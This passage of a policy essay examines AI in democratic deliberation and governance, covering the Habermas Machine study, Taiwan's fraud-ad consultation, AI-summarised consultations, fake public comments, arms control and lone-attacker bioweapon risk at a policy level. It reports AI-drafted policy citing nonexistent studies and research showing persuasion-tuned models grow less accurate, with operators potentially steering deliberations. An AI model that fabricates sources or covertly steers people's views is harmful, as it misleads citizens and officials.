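Someone still has to decide how strict such a law should be, and most voters and legislators have little time to study the question. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether AI could help groups of ordinary people find a common position. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that fair and open discussion can lead people to agreement. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain.

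A group typically had about five members and went through these steps:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model read the opinions and drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system held a simulated election to pick the best ones.
4. The members ranked those themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
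5. The language model drafted new statements that took account of the criticisms, and the group chose again.

The Habermas Machine's election compared statements two at a time, and a statement that beat every other one won. In a group of five, three people who ranked the same statement first could therefore outvote two who hated it. Community Notes, by contrast, requires support from people who usually disagree. In the Habermas Machine, the minority influenced the result mainly through the drafting, and the researchers found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority.

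To see whether AI did this better than a person, the researchers had some participants act as mediators and write statements from the same opinions. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

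A 56% preference is a modest advantage over amateur mediators. Professional mediators might have done better, though few towns could afford one for every five residents. The system also did not check facts, so a group could unite behind a false belief. Agreement can also be too vague to be useful. Nearly everyone would accept the statement "The government should balance safety and privacy," but it would not help a legislator decide whether to allow the scanning of private messages. No law or budget depended on what these groups said, so nobody had a reason to manipulate them.

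### Trials with real decisions

Taiwan has come closest to using such methods to make law. In March 2024 its digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. It chose 447 of them who together reflected the population. They met in small groups by video with an automated moderator, and language models helped summarise what they said. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made platforms verify their advertisers, one of the measures the participants had favoured. The discussion may have strengthened the case for the law, but the government already wanted to act against the scams, so it is unclear whether the discussion changed the outcome.

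In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the city over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and AI from Google sorted the results. Over 2,300 ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. That was more than the city could carry out, so officials still had to choose among them. The participants were also volunteers, who may not have been representative of the city.

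Public consultations produce far more text than officials can easily read. In early 2024 the Australian securities regulator tested a language model's ability to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who did not know which summaries came from AI gave the AI summaries 47% of the available points and the human ones 81%. The AI often missed the context or emphasised the wrong things. By May 2025 the British government was reporting much better results with a newer tool, Consult, which sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into nearly the same themes as officials did. Because the themes matched so closely, the tool is useful for saving time but gave ministers no new reason to decide differently. Officials should keep reading a sample themselves, for the same reason that doctors need some practice without AI.

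In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The law was apparently sensible, but his colleagues had no chance to consider whether its origin mattered. In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner used AI to draft a policy on mobile phones in schools. The draft cited studies that did not exist, and some of the errors were still in the version the state board voted on.

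People can also use AI to flood a consultation with fake comments. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance and submitted them to the government. Before he withdrew them, they accounted for more than half of the comments received, and people asked to distinguish them from real comments did no better than chance. Language models have become much better since. A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery is harder to attack in this way because an attacker cannot fill its seats with fake people.

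These trials show that AI can help a government hear from more people. There is much less evidence that it has led any government to make a better decision.

### Slow institutions and competing states

The US government published its first voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010 and did not make screening a firm condition of federal research funding until 2026. If METR is right that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, then during the two years a law might take to pass, the company would make as much progress as it used to make in four.

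Legislatures can help institutions move faster by giving agencies emergency powers in advance, with limits and an expiry date. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States three weeks after the company applied, because Congress had created an emergency procedure years earlier. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would instead slow the technology. It would give testers some time but legislators almost none, so it would help only if the government already had the power to act on what the testers found.

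A country that restrains its own companies may also fear that others will overtake it. All the members of the G20, including China and Russia, have recently endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation and discourage new regulatory agencies. The history of arms control suggests that states can make stronger agreements work, but only with inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had confirmed by 2023 that its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

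AI has no comparable inspection system. Amodei welcomes the hotline that the United States and China have set up for reporting AI incidents. It could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but neither country can use it to check what the other is building.

### Bad choices and persuasive advisers

Voters can understand a danger and still decide to do nothing about it. Americans lived through COVID-19 and then elected a government that cut public health agencies. Experts or an unaccountable state ruling without elections would make mistakes too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992. A free press and an opposition would have made that lie much harder to keep up.

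This argument for democracy is good where a country survives its mistakes and can learn from them, but weak for the kind of weapon Bostrom fears, which might leave no one alive to learn. A democracy would have to act on warnings of such dangers rather than on experience, and democracies have a poor record of doing that.

AI advice might improve that record, but it can also steer the people who receive it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on conversations between nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models less accurate. A company or government running a deliberation system could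 use the same methods, and participants might mistake the result for agreement they had reached themselves.

The best safeguard is probably to make steering easy to detect. An assembly could run two systems from different companies on the same opinions and compare what they emphasise. It could also publish the instructions given to each system and require every sentence of a group statement to cite the contributions it draws on. Participants should be able to reject the statement and write their own. None of this would reveal a bias that both systems share, so some groups should deliberate without AI for comparison. Nobody has yet tested these safeguards against an operator who was trying hard to steer the outcome.

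### A lone attacker

Suppose a man with some laboratory training decides to make a pandemic virus and tells no one. Neither an auditor at an AI company nor a citizens' assembly will find out about him. Unless he draws attention to himself, as Larry Wayne Harris did by phoning about his order, the police may have no one to investigate.

Institutions can still make his project harder. Rules for AI developers can keep the best models from giving him the steps he doesn't know, and a law on DNA synthesis can stop him from buying from suppliers that do not screen. In the earlier example, a million capable people, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of attacking, produced a yearly risk of 63%. If these measures left only 100,000 people capable, the risk would fall to 9.5%. The police would have to stop nine out of ten attempts to reduce the risk as much, while these measures would not require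 anyone to identify the attackers.

The rules would do little against someone who already has the skills and materials, or who can run a capable model on his own computer with its safeguards removed. Once a company has published a model's weights, a regulator cannot recall every copy, so it would have to act before publication. A legislature could not respond in the days between the release of a pathogen and the first cases, so the outcome would depend on decisions it had made years earlier about laboratories, air filters and vaccines.
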